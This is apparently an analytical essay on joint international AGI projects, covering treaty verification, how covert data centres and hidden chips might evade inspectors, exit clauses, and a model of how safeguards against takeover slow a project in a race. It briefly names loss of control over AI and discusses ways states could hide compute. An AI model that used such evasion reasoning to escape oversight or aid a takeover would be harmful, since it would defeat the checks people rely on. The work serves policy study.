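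In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a secret biological weapons programme but had little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Even then the British and American governments mostly complained in private. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

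The convention had no inspectors, and a defector exposed the Soviet programme only fourteen years after the convention entered into force in 1975. If that was a typical wait, the chance of exposure in any one year was only about 7 per cent. The penalty for exposure was also small, so Soviet leaders had little to fear from cheating. Distrust may also have contributed, since some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

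The Soviet Union, however, was deceiving its main enemy and had no joint project to lose. Members of an AGI project would have colleagues in one another's laboratories and would lose much more if expelled. They should still worry about disguised programmes, because a commercial data centre can train a forbidden model just as a vaccine factory can make weapons.

Nuclear inspectors have done better. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists four clandestine efforts discovered from 1991 onwards, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and assumes a detection chance of about 90 per cent. The coup-proofed regimes in Iraq and Syria were both breaking their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That fits Brown and colleagues' argument, though both also faced a nuclear-armed enemy, Israel.

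The quality of inspection seems to have mattered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures among the strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties, but some among their weaker predecessors. Before 1991, for instance, inspectors in Iraq mostly visited the sites that Iraq had declared. The strongest systems' record can't rule out undetected programmes, but it suggests that governments can do better than a treaty that relies on trust.

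### Would a veto calm members or frustrate them?

A veto might remove a reason for members to start covert programmes. A member has less need for a programme of its own if it can stop the project from being turned against it or block its own expulsion. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

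But in a project with nine vetoes, each founder is reassured by its own veto and can be delayed by the other eight. With the invented numbers above, these effects can nearly balance. If vetoes cut the feared chance of betrayal from 25 to 10 per cent, but also made the project as slow as in the table's second row, deterring cheating would require a 50 per cent chance of detection. That is slightly worse than the 48 per cent required under distrust without vetoes. If the vetoes covered so few decisions that they caused no delay, the required chance would fall to 38 per cent.

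West Germany's decision not to build a nuclear bomb gives the reassurance argument some support. One American motive for the Multilateral Force, the fleet with mixed crews, was to give the Germans a share in nuclear weapons without a bomb of their own. The fleet was never formed, but West Germany still signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. American troops on its territory and a seat on NATO's nuclear planning group may have been enough to reassure it. But West Germany also depended on the United States for its defence and had renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954, so building a bomb could have put that protection at risk and would have broken its pledge, whatever its allies offered.

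Forethought's design offers narrower reassurance. Unlocking the stored model weights takes six founders, so any four could prevent it by refusing, although none of the smaller founders could block a vote alone.

### Finding hidden chips

A covert programme that trained its own models would need a data centre, and researchers have begun to estimate how small one would have to be to escape notice. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) measure size in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip Nvidia launched in 2022. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its test sample but missed all four below it.

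The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

Sales records can narrow the search for hidden chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A member could therefore hide more chips by setting them aside before joining than by buying them secretly afterwards, when its partners would be watching the factories.

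Electricity use would not always reveal a covert programme. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much without using the public grid. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists among the main difficulties for inspectors.

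The seabed would be a poor place to hide a data centre. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that power and cooling would be manageable underwater, but repairs would not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and technicians often fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues think a country breaking a treaty would be more likely to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial site.

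How far a hidden programme could get with few chips is more uncertain. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), inspectors could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

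A follow-up post, *Plan A*, estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power for research makes such an explosion six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. A programme with 1.5 per cent of the chips has about a 67th of the computing power. If every tenfold cut has the same effect, its explosion would be about 26 times slower, taking 13 years instead of six months. The likely range gives about five to 22 years, so the result is very sensitive to the assumed slowdown per tenfold cut.

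These estimates are probably too optimistic for a joint project, because they concern a cheat doing most of its own research. A member's staff would know the joint project's methods, as Penney knew those of Los Alamos. If they could also copy the weights, the member could skip the training, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than developing one. The members would then gain more from guarding the weights than from searching for secret data centres.

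Research on new methods is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

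Scher lists whistleblowers first among ways to uncover covert projects. He suggests offering their families asylum and paying rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects. Relying on whistleblowers seems sensible, since a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but it would work less well if AI systems did most of the secret research.

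### Leaving openly

A right to leave would give a dissatisfied member an alternative to cheating. Finke recommends letting states withdraw from an agreement to limit AI in extraordinary circumstances, after four months' notice. He bases the notice period on how quickly a state outside the agreement might catch up, since the fastest builders have finished a large data centre in about four months. Only about a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

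Governments could still abuse a right to withdraw. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. A member of an AGI project might likewise prepare in secret and announce its withdrawal only when it was ready.

How much a member gained from a covert programme would depend on how quickly the others could respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. A secret start is worth little if the remaining members can speed up at once, but the defector keeps its lead for longer if they first need a new budget, a vote and somewhere to put the chips.

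An exit clause for a joint project would also have to specify what a departing member could take with it. If members could take a copy of the weights, joining the project would be an easy way to start a national programme. But a member that could take nothing would be in Britain's position in 1946, and might start its own programme early in case it ever had to leave.

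## Would a slower joint project be overtaken by rivals?

A joint project slowed by a check may still beat its rivals. The outcome depends on how much the check slows it, how far ahead it is, how much pooling resources speeds it up, how much work is left, and whether anyone else is free to compete.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the strongest rival makes one month of progress each month. Pooling money, chips and researchers multiplies the joint project's speed by *p*, and checks waste a fraction *c* of it, so the project moves at *p*(1 − *c*). If it starts *L* months ahead, its lead after *t* months is

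*L* + (*p*(1 − *c*) − 1)*t*

If the project starts with a six-month lead, checks slow it by 30 per cent and pooling brings no gain (*p* = 1), then it loses 0.3 months of its lead every month and the rival catches up after 20 months. If pooling makes the project a fifth faster (*p* = 1.2), it moves at 0.84 of the rival's speed and the lead lasts 37.5 months. With that pooling gain, checks that slow the project by less than about 17 per cent wouldn't shrink the lead.

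The lead only has to last until the project builds AGI. If the project has *D* months of progress left to make, it needs *D*/(*p*(1 − *c*)) months, while the rival needs *D* + *L*. The project finishes first if

*p*(1 − *c*) > *D*/(*D* + *L*)

The table gives the highest cost of checks at which the project still wins without any pooling gain.

| Progress left | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
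|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 years | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 5 years | 5% | 9% | 17% |

So a project close to its goal can adopt checks that would make a project five years away lose the race. The danger of a takeover is also greatest near the end, when the AI is most capable. The members could therefore agree at the start on light checks that tighten as the models improve. But nobody knows how much progress is left, and a project that tightened its checks too early could lose.

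The rival's own precautions also matter. Pilster and Böhmelt expected the damage from coup-proofing to depend on how much more one army was coup-proofed than the other, and the same should be true of two AI projects. An authoritarian government that fears its own researchers might vet them for loyalty and limit what they can tell one another. If that slowed it by 16 per cent, it would never catch the project in the second example.

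### What the current gaps measure

Most published estimates of who is ahead concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days these models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

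If checks slow the project by 30 per cent and pooling does not speed it up, rivals would close a three-month lead in ten months and a lead of six to seven months in 20 to 23 months. Which of these two published estimates of the lead is used matters about as much as whether pooling makes the project a fifth faster.

Other measurements give different gaps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on a general index of ability.

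These figures compare models that developers chose to release, so they don't measure the gap between secret national efforts. A government programme might have a better model that it keeps secret. The gap between open and closed models also isn't the gap between China and the United States. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as the Chinese one, but that doesn't mean America trails China by three months.

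A follower can also catch up by imitation, for example by training its model on a better model's answers. That gets much harder if the leader stops selling access to its model, so a secret project might keep a longer lead than today's companies do. But a government could combine the chips of several competing companies and close the gap faster than any of them could alone.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a joint project that hired one American company and did not restrict the others would have a shorter lead over those companies than over China.

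### Theft and AI that speeds up research

The model assumes that a lead shrinks gradually, but a thief could erase most of it in a day by copying the weights. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other, or the other steals them, so a model's quality depends mainly on the computing power behind it. If so, the joint project's supply of chips will matter more than its head start.

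Suppose thieves have a 3 per cent chance each month of copying the project's best model. The project then has a 54 per cent chance of getting through 20 months without a theft. If a security check halved the monthly risk, that chance would rise to 74 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a check that slows the work a little could still make the lead last longer on average. However, involving nine governments could just as easily raise the risk of theft.

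Leaving out AI that does AI research is a larger omission, because such AI makes a project's speed depend on the progress it has already made. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

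A difference of a few months in the initial lead can decide whether the gap widens or closes. Suppose that each year's worth of progress doubles a developer's speed. A six-month lead then makes the project 1.41 times as fast as its rival before any checks. Checks that slow the project by 30 per cent reduce this to 0.99, so the lead hardly shrinks at first. If pooling also makes the project a fifth faster, it is 1.19 times as fast as its rival and pulls further ahead. But a three-month lead makes the project only 1.19 times as fast before checks. The same checks reduce this to 0.83 if pooling adds nothing, and the rival catches up.

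The project has this advantage only if it uses its newest models for its own research and rivals can't use them for theirs. Members afraid of a takeover might want to restrict the project's use of those models for research.

### A six-week delay that may cost three days

Anthropic's postponement of its next model is a small example of the time a developer loses by slowing down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November 2026, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation given by Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. The company put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to secure the weights better and improve alignment, so that the model more reliably does what its developers intend.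 Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead if subtracted directly. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

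The two numbers can differ so much because pretraining is only one input. While pretraining is delayed, researchers can still test new methods, improve existing models and use the freed chips for other experiments. Pretraining then starts with better methods, which improve the finished model and make up some of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have used the chips for later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay slowed Anthropic even less.

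A shorter wait can cause a longer delay if it comes at a different stage of development. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day version would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

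Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period for every new AI model would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new AI model. It is much shorter than if all research stopped during each wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If there were six more generations and all work stopped for 60 days at each, the delay would be 360 days.

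So the slowdown from checks, *c*, depends on which work they interrupt, and isn't simply the share of days on which something has to wait for permission. A vote that holds up one training run might delay a joint project by a few days, while a short wait before each new model can be used for research might delay it by weeks. The members should worry most about checks that interrupt work that speeds up later work. However, all these estimates come from one group's model, so Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock doesn't make them much more reliable. Lifland also says the uncertainty around his medians is high.

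### Should anyone be racing?

Some people think falling behind is the greater danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view and identify four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, who that is matters a great deal to a country's security, and some other country is already racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a check that lets an authoritarian rival win protects nobody, because the rival could impose its will on all the members.

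Anthropic argues in a policy paper that Chinese laboratories are not far behind, have world-class talent and mainly lack computing power, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls. This argument supports tighter controls on chips more clearly than it supports weaker checks on a joint project. In the lead model, slowing the rival by 10 per cent protects the lead as much as speeding up the project by 10 per cent of the rival's speed, and it lets the members keep their safeguards.

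Others want a lead so that they can use it to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks coordinated pacing could provide that time without the United States losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

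A joint project might produce the time he wants. If pooling made it 50 per cent faster and checks then slowed it by 10 per cent, it would gain 0.35 months of lead every month, and after two years a six-month lead would have grown to about 14 months. The members could then stop for a year of testing and still be ahead. But they would have to want to stop, and a government that has worked hard for a 14-month lead may prefer to keep going until it has a 20-month one.

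Lifland doubts that a lead can provide enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard for an international agreement. He would resume development only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and he would then go as slowly as possible without losing.

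Olle Häggström would stop development rather than only slow it. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where going a little more slowly doesn't remove the danger. This is a strong argument if the danger is close, but it doesn't settle what one developer should do when the others won't stop, which is the problem that worries Amodei.

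Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing because they think even the winner would be worse off. They describe the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two countries gets 3 points if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races. A country then gets more points by racing whatever the other does, although both get more if neither races than if both do.

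Critics reply that these scores omit most of the danger, including war to stop a rival from getting AGI and loss of control over the AI itself. Suppose the added risk from any race lowers both countries' scores by 1.5 points, another invented number. A country that races while the other holds back now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. But a country that holds back while the other races gets −1.5, compared with 0.5 if it races too. Each country now does best by matching the other's choice.

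The argument therefore depends heavily on what China intends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent certain to race, but find that certainty implausible. Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to win could provoke it. Outsiders can't observe a government's intentions well, and those intentions might change quickly once AI began to transform a rival's army. Still, it would be odd to accept heavy risks to beat a competitor that wasn't racing.

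This objection also applies to the lead model, which fixes the rival's speed at 1. If an alliance of nine countries frightened China into working 30 per cent faster, the 37.5-month lead in the earlier example would last only 13 months. If the project's checks instead convinced China that nobody could use the AI to attack it, and China slowed by 16 per cent, the lead would never shrink. But checks might not reassure an outsider, because nearly all of those in Forethought's design protect the founders from one another.

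Being second would also be less of a disaster if AGI didn't bring domination, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether it would. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. A country that could still deter an attack might tolerate being several months behind.

### Enforced monopoly or free rivals

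Everything so far assumes that rivals are free to compete. If a joint project has an enforced monopoly, an agreement or control over chips keeps everyone else from building a comparable system.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If enforcement held every rival to a tenth of the joint project's computing power, the project could lose up to five sixths of its speed to checks before a rival matched it. At the low end of the group's range, where the cut makes the explosion only 3.5 times slower, the project could lose about 70 per cent.

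Delay would still make people wait longer for new medicines. The project's monopoly also might not last, since better methods reduce the number of chips a rival needs. A very slow project could outlast the controls that protected it, especially if a member was hiding chips of its own. But ordinary delays of a few weeks would matter far less than they do in a close race.

Limits on AI development can be enforced without a single joint project. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and requiring more transparency, while spreading power across more companies and countries. If the limits bind everyone, no developer gains by dropping its safeguards, and there are still several developers to check one another.

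Governments may not be able to bind all developers at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with domestic regulation, although international coordination comes first in the group's own scenario. Domestic rules could stop American companies from overtaking one another by cutting corners, but they would not bind Chinese developers, so any delay would reduce the United States' lead over China.

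The same problem would be worse for a joint project that absorbed the leading American companies while China stayed outside. Its members would need strong internal checks because the project would have absorbed the domestic competitors that might have resisted a takeover, and China could still benefit from every month of delay the checks caused.
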